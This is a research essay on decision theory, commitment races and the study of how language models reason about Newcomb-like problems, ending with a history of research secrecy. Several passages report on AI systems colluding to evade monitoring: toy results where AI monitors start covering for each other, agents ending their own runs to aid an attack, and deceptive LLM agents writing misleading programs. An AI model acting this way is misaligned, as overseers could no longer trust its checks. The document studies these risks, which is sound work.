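The system in the example could meet the first condition by demanding 60% from everyone, and still cause the war. Only the second condition would rule out its higher demand. Researchers have not settled whether the second condition is necessary. It may also be harder to meet, because it applies to every earlier decision that the prospect of a surrogate goal might have influenced. Oesterheld describes someone who plans to put an AI in charge of his resources in 20 years and makes riskier decisions in the meantime because he knows it will have a surrogate goal. Vojtech Kovarik has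 also objected that discussions of surrogate goals frame the choice unrealistically.

The usual reply is to adopt the surrogate goal before making any other bargaining commitments. An agent that already has the goal will dislike the surrogate threat as much as the original one, so it has no reason to raise its demands. This works if the agent itself makes the later decisions, but it does not stop the agent's owner, who knows the threats are now harmless, from taking more risks.

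Oesterheld has also pointed out that a surrogate goal may be better for Bob than his agent's default behaviour but not better than every alternative, such as refusing all threats. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024), DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé try to close this gap in the justification by looking for changes that improve on whatever strategies the parties start with. Surrogate goals can pass this kind of test in Bob's case. If his agent refuses all threats, including surrogate ones, a threatener who carries out her threat anyway burns her own money instead of destroying his.

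Parties might also insist on different safe improvements, which would recreate the original bargaining problem. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé give conditions under which both would accept a fallback that leaves neither worse off than if it had conceded completely. If one party demands 60% of a resource and the other demands 70%, the first would get 30% by conceding and the second would get 40%. A fallback that gives them exactly those shares wastes less than a war that destroys everything, and neither party has a reason to provoke a conflict, since each could have had the same share by conceding.

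Those conditions include beliefs that the parties may not hold, such as the belief that rivals who reject the scheme will not bargain harder against those who accept it. Each party must also verify how the other would have responded to different commitments. According to DiGiovanni, one of the proposed algorithms needs reworking because it offers the fallback unconditionally, which gives rivals a reason to demand more.

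DiGiovanni expects advanced AI systems to use safe improvements by default, but not with overwhelming probability. Early systems might make crude commitments that exclude them, and developers might rule them out by accident. For example, a developer might forbid an AI to change its values without human approval, as a sensible precaution against misalignment. If a war between AI systems then killed everyone who could approve a change, the AI could not adopt a surrogate goal. The Center on Long-Term Risk plans to test whether current models endorse commitments that would exclude safe improvements, and to ask AI companies to keep the option open. DiGiovanni reports that current models are mostly poor at reasoning about the subject.

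Of the tools considered here, safe improvements have the strongest case for reducing harm, because when they work as intended they leave each party's demands unchanged. But agents who know about them might change their demands, and no experiment with capable AI bargainers has settled whether they would.

### Commitments that can still change

An updateless agent fixes its policy using its starting beliefs, and Soto's objection was that those beliefs may be bad. In 2023 Nicolas Macé, Jesse Clifton and a co-author proposed a partial remedy, *open-minded updatelessness*, for agents that had not even thought of some possibilities when they committed. It works in four steps:

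1. The agent adopts the policy that looks best given the possibilities it has thought of.
2. Later it thinks of a new possibility.
3. It asks how probable it would have considered that possibility at the outset.
4. It switches to the policy that looks best from those corrected starting beliefs.

For example, suppose an agent in the earlier game of Chicken commits to never yielding because it hasn't considered that some rivals are stubborn. When the possibility occurs to it, it judges that it would have given such rivals a probability of 25% if it had thought of them before committing. Never yielding is then worth 1 − 11 × 0.25 = −1.75 on average, and yielding is worth −1, so the agent changes its policy. If it would have given them only 10%, never yielding is worth −0.1, and it keeps the policy even against a rival that looks stubborn. A rival therefore gains nothing by merely acting stubborn,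 whereas it could gain by doing so against an agent that updated on everything it saw.

This assumes that an agent can work out honestly what it would have believed before it learned what it now knows. A rival could also exploit this approach to make the agent yield, by telling it about every kind of stubborn opponent and never mentioning the kinds that back down. If only one side is open-minded, the other may gain by keeping its own policy fixed and supplying the arguments. Two open-minded agents who have thought of the same possibilities can still clash if they disagree about how likely those possibilities are. The idea is useful against oversights, but it does not remove the advantage of committing first.

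The *boomerang protocol*, a proposal by a researcher whom Clifton mentored, changes when a commitment takes effect. It needs a shared system for registering commitments, such as a blockchain or an international body, with these rules:

- A commitment becomes binding only after a fixed delay, during which its maker can withdraw it.
- Each party sends in a sealed decision to keep or withdraw its commitment before the delay ends, and reveals the decision afterwards. Anyone who learns a decision early can cancel the commitment, so a party cannot use its decision to intimidate a rival.
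- Only the party that committed later may make its decision depend on the other's.

Suppose a crash is worth −100 to each driver, winning is worth 10 and swerving is worth −20. One second into the game, Alice registers a commitment to dare. Bob registers the same commitment a second later, before he has seen hers. With ordinary commitments they would crash. Under the protocol, Bob can seal the decision "withdraw if Alice keeps hers". If she keeps it, he loses 20 instead of 100, and if she withdraws, he wins. Alice can expect him to do this, so she keeps her commitment unless she thinks there is more than a 27% chance that he will keep his regardless.

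With an additional rule, Alice may also let her decision depend on a later offer. Bob could offer to stop his car, declare her the winner and pay her 1 if she stops too. He would then lose 1 instead of 20, and she would get 11 instead of 10. The delay gives both sides time to discover that their commitments clash and to look for a better outcome.

The protocol works only if everyone uses it. A driver who binds herself outside the system gets the old advantage, since a rival whose commitment is still tentative does better to withdraw it. The proposal therefore depends on making outside commitments expensive or less credible, which its proposer considers the hardest part. A party could also cheat by announcing its decision in public and paying a reliable intermediary to make it binding. Another could ruthlessly keep its commitments to build a reputation.

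The protocol also rewards registering first. Because agents can withdraw a tentative commitment without penalty, they would have a reason to register extreme demands immediately and think about them later. This would be safer than an ordinary commitment race, but the outcome would still depend more on speed than on fairness.

### The transparency trade-off

Most of these tools work better when the parties can see more of each other's reasoning. DiGiovanni has written that he and other researchers at the Center on Long-Term Risk are uncertain whether marginal increases in transparency are good on balance for cooperation between AI systems. He accepts that transparency makes some efficient deals possible, but it also lets a threatener show that a threat is real.

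The Cooperative AI Foundation's 2025 report on multi-agent risks distinguishes miscoordination, conflict and collusion as three ways groups of AI systems can fail. Transparency could reduce miscoordination by letting systems notice that their plans clash. Its effect on conflict depends on whether systems use it to make deals or threats. It may increase collusion, which is harmful when people rely on the systems to check each other.

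Duclaux and colleagues studied this last possibility with eight simple programs playing the prisoner's dilemma. Each program received partial information about which opponent it faced, on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (the opponent's exact identity). It cooperated if it was confident enough that its opponent was one it would want to cooperate with. The researchers then simulated populations in which higher-scoring programs became more common.

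When programs required 80% confidence, every equilibrium was mutual defection at a transparency of 0.47, but every simulated population reached full cooperation at 0.48. When programs required only 50% confidence, the switch to cooperation came at 0.14 or 0.07, depending on the kind of information they received. If real systems behaved similarly, a slight increase in transparency could lead two AI monitors to stop reporting each other and start covering for each other.

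Duclaux and colleagues acknowledge the gap between these toy programs and large language models. But they point to the 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Some agents ended their own runs to get information for others, which suggests that AI systems may collude without any formal means of commitment.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) tested language models more directly in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*. They told some copies of one model, Kimi K2, to maximise their scores, others to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and others to use deception where it helped. Pairs of these agents wrote programs to play a repeated prisoner's dilemma and a coin-collecting game. Over ten rounds, each agent saw its opponent's previous program and rewrote its own.

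The deceptive agents tried to exploit their opponents more often than the other agents did, and only they regularly wrote programs meant to mislead, but they did not score much better than their opponents. When Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner simulated a population in which the more successful types spread, the score-maximisers took over in the coin game. In the prisoner's dilemma, a population of cooperative agents and a population of deceptive agents were each stable, so access to code alone did not determine which type prevailed. This evidence is limited because it comes from a single language model in two-player games, and another language model judged which programs were deceptive.

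Duclaux and colleagues treat transparency as something designers can choose. A developer could let AI systems that bargain for different owners learn more about each other, while restricting what a monitor and the system it watches can learn about each other. That might limit collusion, but the bargaining systems would still be easier to threaten as well as easier to trust.

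## How the ideas could reach AI systems

The dangers and remedies described so far apply to AI only if AI systems come to reason in the ways decision theory describes. That could happen in three ways. Language models learn from text, including papers and forum posts on decision theory. Developers decide how to train a model, and some kinds of training favour one theory's advice. A capable model might also work out the ideas for itself.

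### Asking models what they would do

In 2022, researchers at the AI company Anthropic had a language model write test questions, including new versions of Newcomb's problem, for other language models. The models they tested tended to take one box. The researchers tested this because copies of one model might side with each other when a developer uses one copy to check another's work.

Caspar Oesterheld and his co-authors published a set of handwritten questions about Newcomb-like problems in 2024. The set is now called DTBench and has 537 multiple-choice questions, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. Of these, 407 test capability and have a correct answer, such as what CDT recommends in a given situation. A model that guesses at random gets 40% of them right. The other 130 test attitudes, such as whether the model recommends taking one box, and have no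 agreed answer.

Oesterheld and his co-authors found that models with better capability scores were more likely to choose EDT's answer on the attitude questions. Better models seem to lean more strongly towards EDT, and not just to be better at working out which answer is EDT's. When the researchers took account of how well each model understood the particular scenario, its overall capability score still helped to predict its answers.

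Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 reports the same pattern among the company's recent models. Letting a model think longer also raised its capability score and its agreement with EDT. But DTBench scores attitudes only against CDT and EDT, and FDT agrees with EDT on most of its questions. A model that favors FDT can therefore score as favoring EDT.

Anthropic searched the written reasoning of Mythos 5 and found 102 transcripts in which the model worked out what FDT or a related theory would recommend. In 90 of them, it concluded that FDT and EDT agreed, and it always chose their answer. In the other 12, it concluded that FDT agreed with CDT and not with EDT, and it chose FDT's answer in 10 of them.

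In one transcript, an agent may face a scandal that would cost it $150 million. A perfect predictor sends the agent a letter asking for $100 million, but only if either there is no scandal and the agent will pay, or there is a scandal and the agent will refuse. Once the letter arrives, paying is good news because it means there is no scandal. EDT therefore recommends paying, even though paying does nothing to prevent a scandal. If the chance of a scandal is 1%, an agent that always pays when it gets the letter loses 0.99 × $100 million + 0.01 × $150 million = $100.5 million on average, while one that always refuses loses $1.5 million.

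Mythos 5 recommended refusing, which is the safer disposition for a system that might face extortion. It also recognized the puzzle from Yudkowsky and Soares's paper, recalled that they argue for refusing, and noted that the expected answer was no. The transcript therefore cannot show whether the argument alone would have led the model to the same answer.

### Text that models learn from

That transcript is direct evidence that published research shapes what models write about decision theory. There were signs of this in 2025, when every model tested for *Every Major LLM Endorses Newcomb One-Boxing* chose one box. A reader noticed that some models called the predictor "Omega" and framed the problem as a choice between CDT and EDT, as people on LessWrong do and most philosophers probably would not. The tester was surprised that none mentioned timeless, updateless or functional decision theory.

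Newer models readily name these theories. When researchers asked Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol which decision theory they preferred, each chose FDT 100 times out of 100. These answers don't simply repeat the majority view among experts, because few academic philosophers support FDT, and more of them favour taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem than taking one.

Some of the preference may come from better reasoning instead of particular texts, but the pattern differs between companies. On DTBench, more capable Anthropic models tend to reject CDT's answers more often, with a correlation of 0.97, where 1 would be a perfect match. Among OpenAI's models, the correlation is 0.55. Something about how Anthropic trains its models may therefore contribute. Suggested causes include a larger share of text from LessWrong and training in which several AI systems interact, but nobody outside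 the company has established the cause.

Changing a puzzle is one way to test whether a model is reasoning or repeating a remembered answer. *Every Major LLM is a 1-Box Smoking Thirder* put Newcomb's problem to seven models in early 2026, and all of them took one box. It then asked whether they would change their answer if the $1,000,000 became $1,001. With a predictor who is right 99% of the time, taking one box would then be worth 0.99 × $1,001 = $990.99 on average, and taking both would be worth 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $2,001 = $1,010.01. In this version, EDT and FDT recommend taking both boxes unless the predictor is more than about 99.95% accurate.

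Only DeepSeek and Kimi switched to two boxes. Grok calculated the same two averages as DeepSeek and still took one box. The writer thought this made Grok more principled, but neither EDT nor FDT supports its choice at that accuracy, so Grok may have been repeating the well-known answer. Claude also took one box, apparently because it assumed that the predictor never errs, which would justify the choice. The test consisted of a few informal conversations, and the wording may have affected the answers.

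The same models mostly chose to smoke in the lesion case, where simple EDT recommends against it. The combination of one-boxing and smoking fits FDT better than CDT or simple EDT. Yet models can know both sets of arguments without consistently accepting either. Another tester found that Fable 5 takes both boxes when asked plainly, but only one when told to ignore the consensus among philosophers and give its own position.

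### Training that favours a theory

A developer might deliberately give a system a particular decision theory. *Approval-directed agency and the decision theory of Newcomb-like problems* (2019) examined how someone would implement a given theory in an AI. A developer might also do this by accident, as Bell and colleagues' result on reinforcement learning suggested.

*Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner’s dilemmas* reports a test of this on Kimi K2.6, a model made by the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The researchers told Kimi that it was playing against a copy of itself. If both copies cooperated, each got 1 point, and if both defected, each got 0. If only one defected, it got 2 and the other lost 1.

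For each version of the game, Kimi produced 16 attempts, and the researchers scored each attempt by its average result against the other 15. Training then made attempts that scored above the group's average more likely and attempts that scored below it less likely. Suppose 10 attempts cooperate and 6 defect:

- A cooperator meets 9 cooperators and 6 defectors, and averages (9 × 1 − 6 × 1) / 15 = 0.2.
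- A defector meets 10 cooperators and 5 defectors, and averages (10 × 2 + 5 × 0) / 15 = 1.33.
- The group's average is about 0.63, so training encourages defection.

This continues until every copy defects and gets 0, although each would get 1 if they all cooperated. The procedure rewards the choice that does best against whatever the other copies happen to do, which is how CDT evaluates a choice.

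Training ran for 70 steps on 32 versions of the game, such as one in which two stallholders set prices at a fair. Afterwards, Kimi was 3.4 times as likely to answer that CDT is the correct decision theory, although the training did not include that question. On the DTBench attitude questions, 24 answers changed from agreeing only with EDT to agreeing only with CDT, and 2 changed the other way.

The training did not erase what Kimi had learned from text. Before training, Kimi never agreed that cooperating with a twin is irrational, and afterwards it agreed 18 times out of 20. But when the researchers asked whether LessWrong recommends irrational behaviour in the same dilemma, it never agreed, before or after training. In its reasoning, it came around to LessWrong's view. So text and training can push a model towards opposite answers, and the wording of a question can determine which answer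 it gives.

The researchers deliberately made the effect easy to produce, and think it very unlikely that any company would train a commercial model on games so similar to this one. Training with several agents in more varied tasks might push models towards CDT much more weakly, and developers might easily correct for it. Still, the result shows that a developer could change a model's decision theory without intending to. Decision theory research helps here because a developer who had never heard of the twin prisoner's dilemma would be unlikely to check for the change.

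### From answers to conduct

A model's answer to a thought experiment shows that it can produce an argument in response to a particular question. The answer is much weaker evidence of what the model would do if its choice had consequences. A model may give the answer the questioner seems to want, and its stated reasons may not be what produced the answer, as *Every Major LLM Endorses Newcomb One-Boxing* points out.

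Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, gives a more specific reason for doubt. He argues that training tends to reinforce defection, so a model that seeks reward will probably behave as CDT recommends. But such a model might still endorse EDT when discussing philosophy if it expected a reward for doing so. A questionnaire would then detect its stated view but not how it behaves.

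Some test questions also measure something other than decision theory. Emery Cooper, who checked the DTBench questions, gives an example in which an AI assistant notices that a program will produce an agent whose behavior is closer to what CDT recommends than to what EDT recommends. The question asks whether the assistant must warn the programmer. Claude Opus 4.7 answered no in all four attempts, which DTBench counts as the CDT answer. But someone who rejects CDT could think the assistant has no duty to warn the programmer.

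Tests that have models play games come closer to conduct. Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, told nine models how similar they were to the other player in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. The score ranged from 0% to 100% in steps of 10, and each model made 10 choices at every level. Without a score, all the models except the older GPT-4o defected essentially every time. With one, the results differed greatly:

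| Models | Choices as the similarity score rose |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B, Qwen 3.5 27B | Always defected at 0%, and always cooperated from some point between 60% and 80% |
| GPT 5.4 mini | Defected at every level |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Cooperated 70% of the time at 80%, but never at 100% |
| GPT-4o | Mixed both choices at every level, and cooperated slightly more as the score rose |

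Some models treated the score as the probability that the other player would make the same choice. Their own choice then depended on what they assumed a player who didn't match would do. Suppose that mutual cooperation pays 2 each, mutual defection pays 0, a lone defector gets 3 and a lone cooperator loses 1. If a player who doesn't match always defects, then at a 50% score the expected payoff is 0.5 × 2 − 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 for cooperating and 0 for defecting, and cooperating is better at any score above one third. If a player who doesn't match does the opposite, the expected payoff for defecting at 50% is 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, and cooperating is better only above two thirds. Two models with the same decision theory could therefore behave differently, because the theory does not settle what to assume about players who don't match.

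Kundu and colleagues had another model classify the reasoning behind the choices. Pursuing its own payoff was important to every model, and concern for the total payoff was mostly absent. As the score rose, models increasingly reasoned that similar players would choose alike. The models seem to have cooperated because they thought it was in their own interest. *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents*, a larger study by Cuhel, Za and Panos of seven models and more than 200,000 decisions, found that models cooperated as much with a stranger whose choices were correlated with theirs as with a copy.

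Less reassuringly, the source of the similarity score barely mattered. Gemini and Claude responded even to scores that were random noise. A dishonest partner might therefore get such a model to cooperate by claiming a similarity that doesn't exist, and then defect. This is a practical form of the worry that agents may adopt acausal reasoning without learning when it applies. The payoffs were points in a described game, so the experiment cannot show how often a model would make this mistake with real money. None of these tests measured whether a model would give in to a distant threatener or commit itself too early.

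### Whether an AI would repair its own theory

The early Singularity Institute expected the first powerful AI to start with many flaws and then improve itself repeatedly. In a LessWrong discussion, Eli Tyre asked why the AI would not fix a bad decision theory along with its other flaws. The institute's researchers were working out how agents with bad decision theories lose to others. An AI becoming more intelligent than those researchers could presumably work out the same thing and change its theory before anyone exploited it.

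One reply was that an agent judges possible changes by the theory it already has, so an agent that follows CDT will build Son-of-CDT and see nothing left to repair. Another participant generalised this by comparing decision theories to values, since a miser would not necessarily become generous by becoming more intelligent. An agent with a false belief about the world will make predictions that fail, and a more intelligent agent will notice the failures sooner. But a CDT agent that ends up poor in Newcomb's problem can say that the predictor rewarded irrationality, and more intelligence would not necessarily make it see the loss as a mistake.

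On this view, designers might need to build systems that avoid acting on any decision theory that people could reject after reflection, and that help people think through decision theory. The participant who suggested this had no opinion on whether this approach would work better for decision theories than for values.

A critic strongly disagreed with the comparison with values and thought greater intelligence was extremely likely to lead agents to cooperate with their own copies. The reply was that CDT agents would rewrite themselves to cooperate with copies, but only with those whose behaviour the rewriting could physically affect. They would not come to cooperate with twins too far away for any signal to reach, though an agent that started with EDT might.

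The critic accepted this exception but thought it still left a great deal of convergence. He compared decision theories to the starting probabilities that people bring to evidence. Suppose one person thinks there is a 10% chance that a coin is weighted to land heads 80% of the time rather than fair, and another thinks the chance is 90%. If the coin lands heads 16 times in 20 tosses, they should move to about 84% and 99.8%, while someone who started at exactly zero stays there. Most starting points therefore lead to similar conclusions, but a few never do. The critic guessed that decision theories fall into classes in the same way, and that all the minds anyone actually builds will fall into one class, but he was not confident and said that nobody had studied the question.

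Both sides agree that an agent is likely to repair a weakness if the results are losses by the standards of its own decision theory. They also agree that it may never repair a weakness whose results are not losses by those standards, such as the one that Son-of-CDT keeps. They disagree mostly about how many important weaknesses are of this second kind.

Language models also complicate the argument, because they do not start out as pure CDT agents. The newest ones tend to say they prefer FDT, though Kimi's training shows that a model can be easy to move towards CDT. An AI with a mixture of views might settle on any of several theories, depending on which one guided its first serious attempt to reform itself.

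MIRI's reason for studying decision theory did not depend on winning this argument. Rob Bensinger explained that MIRI's circle would accept an AI that came to reason correctly by accident, as long as it was safe. MIRI was troubled that CDT and EDT both give strange advice in some cases, which suggested that people misunderstood something basic about how decisions work. Clearing up that confusion would help researchers understand the systems they were building, even if they never wrote a decision theory into one.

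### Doing the philosophy badly

Wei Dai thinks an AI would ideally solve decision theory for itself, by doing good philosophy rather than by applying whatever theory it started with. Any theory that people write down now may have a flaw that other agents can exploit. He would therefore have an AI use its extra computing power for philosophy first, until that reasoning justified doing something else.

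He fears that the AI would reason badly and reach a wrong answer. He worries less that it would adopt CDT or Son-of-CDT than that it would make a subtler mistake, such as simulating a rival for too long in order to study it. A rival that foresaw this would have a reason to commit to accepting only a deal that favoured itself. An AI could make this mistake while believing it was being careful.

In 2012, Yudkowsky was sceptical of any proposal to have an AI answer a philosophical question that its designers could not answer themselves. He argued that such problems are hard because people do not know what procedure would give the right answer, and that if they did, they could probably find the answer with little computing power. He compared the proposal to a claim that someone had written a program that would solve the problem of free will after a thousand years of computing time. Dai and Yudkowsky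 both think that an AI could easily get philosophy wrong, but Yudkowsky concluded that people have to do more of the work beforehand.

Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*, offer some evidence on how well models reason about questions that have no checkable answer. Their index combines three tests:

- The first compares a model's ratings of philosophical and AI-related arguments with expert ratings, and makes up 60% of the score.
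- The second checks whether the model's stated probabilities and preferences are consistent with one another.
- The third consists of the 407 DTBench capability questions.

Claude Fable 5 answered 98% of the DTBench questions correctly. On the argument test, the best overall score was 73.6, by Claude Opus 5, out of a practical maximum of about 91. Models are far better at knowing what each decision theory recommends than at judging which arguments for a theory are good, and Dai's fear concerns the ability to judge arguments. The scores have risen steadily since late 2024, and Cooper and colleagues loosely expect the best models to approach the limit of the argument test within about a year.

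A model that reached that limit would still not settle the matter, because it would judge arguments about as well as the one researcher who supplied nearly all the expert ratings. No researcher has solved the commitment races problem. Seventy training steps on a simple game also changed Kimi's opinion of a philosophical theory without giving it any new argument for that theory. A developer who asked such a model to settle the question could get an answer that reflected its training.

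### Decisions people make first

DiGiovanni accepts that people can safely leave some of these problems to AI, but fewer than Tyre's question suggests. The main difficulty is that early systems may have to act on commitments their developers chose for them, before any system is wise enough to reconsider those commitments. His example is a developer who trains a system to follow a fair bargaining policy but adds nothing to make it robust. Such a system could still clash with one built on a different idea of fairness. DiGiovanni studies the problem partly so that he can recognise such decisions and advise against them.

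He also doubts that the first highly capable systems will be good at handling commitment races. A system could be good at solving problems alone, or at working with others towards a shared goal, without being good at this, and it may have had little practice. He thinks it would be complacent to assume that such a system will think about races better than people who have specialised in them. Some useful steps may also need to start early, such as finding ways for systems to make cooperative commitments that others can believe.

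DiGiovanni also doubts that there is one right decision theory for all systems to discover, at least in time for the most important decisions. An AI that faithfully served its owners' aims might therefore take a gamble that was rational under its own decision theory but reckless under theirs. He suggests that developers should at least instruct systems to be cautious about difficult problems like this when the systems might have to decide without consulting anyone.

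Instructing an AI system to be cautious and ask people for advice would take little effort and would not require anyone to solve decision theory. But the system would be only as safe as the advice it gets, so the people it consults need to understand commitment races and extortion well enough to answer well.

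## What researchers have kept private, and why

Some researchers have held work back. They give several reasons, most of which have little to do with any danger in decision theory.

### Timeless decision theory as a test

Yudkowsky told readers that he had solved Newcomb's problem but did not yet explain how. He said his solution, timeless decision theory (TDT), would take a long series of posts to present. He offered to write a doctoral thesis on it if a university would let him do so without taking years of classes.

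According to Dai, another reason for the delay was that Yudkowsky wanted to test people's competence in philosophy and in research on Friendly AI, meaning AI that reliably serves human values. Yudkowsky dropped hints on LessWrong, mostly that the theory concerned Newcomb's problem and cooperation in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. He also had people at the Singularity Institute try to work out what he had found. None of them got very close before Dai published his own theory.

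*Towards a New Decision Theory* came out of this guessing. Dai began the post by saying that Yudkowsky seemed unlikely to publish soon, so he would try to build an alternative from ideas on the forum and a few of his own. He had already explored similar ideas while working on puzzles about how to reason from the fact that one exists as a particular observer, but had mostly given up on anyone being interested. He had also accepted the usual academic view that a rational agent defects in the one-shot prisoner's dilemma and takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem. Yudkowsky's hints led him to connect decision theory with AI safety.

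The secrecy annoyed some readers. One asked what people who mentioned TDT thought they were talking about, since Yudkowsky had not published it. Dai complained that Yudkowsky could have saved people a lot of guessing by saying earlier that the theory mainly concerned uncertainty about the results of calculations. Yudkowsky answered with *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* (2009), a list of ideas from which a reader with the right background could reconstruct the theory. He said a proper explanation would need a small book, and he was not sure writing it would be the best use of his time. The institute published his paper the following year, and *The $125,000 Summer Singularity Challenge*, a fundraising appeal, later described it as "much-awaited".

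None of these explanations is based on the theory being hazardous, and Yudkowsky discussed its more dangerous uses in public. In the comments under his summary, he and Dai debated how agents that reason about each other settle who acts first, the central question in commitment races. Yudkowsky called it an open problem. He compared some of the possible tactics to throwing away the steering wheel in Chicken and said he would not try them in real life.

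*2018 Update* (Soares, 2018) quotes Anna Salamon, a MIRI board member, recalling that the institute tried hard to make sure logical induction "wasn't dangerous" before releasing it, and did something similar with timeless decision theory (TDT). Logical induction is a method of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved.

Salamon did not say what danger the institute was looking for. It may have worried about helping people build powerful AI. Yudkowsky once wrote that a full theory of how decision systems can reason about themselves would also be a theory of how to build a self-improving AI, and that people could use it for destruction sooner than for any good purpose. A LessWrong reader thought he meant a theory of self-modifying agents, not TDT. The institute published TDT despite whatever concern it had.

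### Whether the ideas would have spread anyway

The test also gives some evidence of what would have happened if nobody had published these ideas. Dai now thinks decision theory, and UDT in particular, became a central concern in AI safety by a fluke, which he attributes to Yudkowsky's influence. He saw little interest in decision theory as a safety issue at AI companies, where that influence is weaker, and little interest in UDT among academic philosophers, who study decision theory for their own reasons.

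A critic replied that many questions about decision theory become fairly obvious once people think about digital minds and simulations. He guessed that ideas like FDT would then have become popular among people like his colleagues. Dai offered the test as evidence against this, since the people at the institute failed to find the theory even though they had hints and had been assigned to look for it. Gary Drescher, who was independently looking for a theory that takes one box and cooperates, tried several ideas and remained unconvinced by UDT. Dai guessed that someone might eventually have invented something similar, but that it would have been one idea among many.

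This evidence is thin because it comes from the people around one small institute. It also does not fully contradict the critic, since a question can be obvious even when its answer is not. If Dai is right, keeping quiet in 2009 could have delayed UDT considerably. It could not have the same effect now, because language models have already learned these theories from public text.

### The removal of Roko's post

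Yudkowsky's response to Roko's argument about a future AI that punishes people is the clearest case of someone suppressing an idea in this field because it might do harm. He deleted the July 2010 post and the discussion below it, and banned the subject from LessWrong for several years.

He gave two reasons in an angry comment at the time. One was that the post gave people horrible nightmares. The other was that the idea itself might be dangerous, because distant superintelligences might gain a motive to carry out blackmail, but only against people who thought about them in sufficient detail. Even then, he doubted that anyone foolish enough to try thinking about them this way knew enough to be at risk.

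Yudkowsky later said on Reddit that he had been foolish to yell at Roko and that he had never thought Roko's scenario was correct. He was indignant that Roko, believing he had found an idea that would get people tortured for thinking it, had promptly posted it on the internet. He also feared that some unknown variant of the argument might work. He saw no possible benefit to readers from any variant, so he thought the probability that one was real did not matter, since even a tiny chance of harm would be reason enough not to spread it.

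A LessWrong critic complained that Yudkowsky's explanations had varied, since one mentioned only harm to readers and another mentioned superintelligences. His original comment contains both reasons, so he did not invent one afterwards, but it sounds much more alarmed about blackmail than his later account. His actions suggest that he thought the danger was small. As *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk* points out, someone who found it plausible that the argument could be repaired should not have berated its author in a public thread.

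He remained cautious after the ban had become notorious. In 2014, when he explained why he thought the argument failed, he said he knew of other obstacles to it and was keeping them to himself in case the one he had described turned out to be flawed. He added that experts should normally never discuss such hazards, even to explain why a particular proposal doesn't work.

The ban made the argument famous. A few months after the deletion, an anonymous editor added a passage about it to a RationalWiki article, wrongly inferring from Yudkowsky's comments that LessWrong's users accepted the argument. The passage grew into a separate article and remained the main source on the incident for several years, partly because the ban kept LessWrong users from explaining their views on their own site.

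In 2014 the webcomic *xkcd* mentioned the argument, and *Slate* covered it under the headline "The Most Terrifying Thought Experiment of All Time". According to LessWrong, outlets that described the site's users as frightened cited no evidence except the moderation. Gwern, a longtime user, reported that only a few people there seemed to take the idea very seriously. The site has since lifted the ban, though moderators may still delete particularly low-quality discussions.

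### MIRI's nondisclosure policy

In November 2018 MIRI announced that it would keep most of its new results internal unless it made an explicit decision to release them, usually because it expected a specific benefit to safety. Soares gave several reasons for this policy:

- MIRI was in a hurry to reduce the risk of a catastrophe from AI, and its researchers would have insights faster if they did not have to explain and defend each one.
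- Its unfinished ideas would not be very useful to outsiders.
- Some of its insights might help other researchers to make AI more powerful.
- Researchers could think more freely if they did not have to consider that possibility before telling colleagues about an idea.

Soares explained the worry about more powerful AI by comparing MIRI's work to interval arithmetic and probability theory. Interval arithmetic is a way of calculating with a lower and an upper bound instead of a single number. For example, if a number lies between 4 and 9, its square root lies between 2 and 3. This keeps track of possible errors but doesn't make computers any faster, so whoever invented it could publish it safely. Probability theory is not enough on its own to build a program that recognises cats in photographs, but it was central to the discovery of machine learning. Soares thought that if MIRI's work was like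 interval arithmetic, MIRI should share it as widely as possible, but if it was more like probability theory, publishing it might speed up the AI progress that worried MIRI. He thought it very hard to tell in advance which kind an insight would be.

He also said that this uncertainty made many researchers flinch away from ideas whose consequences they had not yet examined. At MIRI's closed retreats, where everyone knew that nothing would leave the room without a long process, they reported thinking more freely and brainstorming more widely. The policy let them have an idea first and decide later whether it was safe to publish.

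The danger Soares describes is faster AI progress, and none of these reasons concerns extortion, rash commitments or acausal reasoning. He mentions functional decision theory as an example of work that machine learning researchers do not use and are not supposed to use.

MIRI also kept publishing decision theory. MIRI's *November 2018 Newsletter* (2018), which announced the policy, listed new public posts on when CDT and EDT agree. It also listed *Embedded Agency*, Scott Garrabrant and Abram Demski's work on agents that are part of the world they reason about. The technical details MIRI withheld came from a newer programme, which involved writing software and looking for an alternative to the usual way of training AI systems, one that would make the systems easier to understand and control.

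The worry about faster progress predates the policy. In a 2011 LessWrong discussion, *How are you going to address the perceived and actual lack of rigor associated with SIAI?*, someone attributed the institute's slow output partly to Yudkowsky's reluctance to release work he thought was relevant to building artificial general intelligence.

The policy was still in use a year after the announcement. MIRI's *2018 in Review* (2019) described it as applying to the institute's research overall. In November 2019, a MIRI researcher who invited questions on the Effective Altruism Forum warned that he could not answer many of them because the policy covered most of his technical work.

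### Private conversations

Dai once asked whether people at the major AI companies discussed decision theory privately, since he could not recall any official paper, blog post or executive's essay that mentioned it. Anthropic had, however, published its tests of Newcomb's problem on language models in 2022. Someone who regularly talked to safety researchers at these companies replied that the subject came up fairly often, when they discussed whether copies of an AI system might collude to defeat a developer's monitoring.

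Dai noted that this concern was narrower than his own. He and others on LessWrong had worried that people might need to solve decision theory before building very powerful AI, because otherwise the AI might fall prey to an acausal threat or a commitment race, or fail to cooperate with other AI systems.

Another reply came from someone who considered decision theory very important for how the future goes but had not spelled out his views in public. He said company employees who agreed with him about the risks of misaligned AI also tended to agree with him about decision theory, and the others had mostly not thought much about it. Neither reply mentioned danger as a reason for privacy. People often discuss unfinished ideas with colleagues without writing them up, so these conversations are weak evidence of deliberate secrecy.

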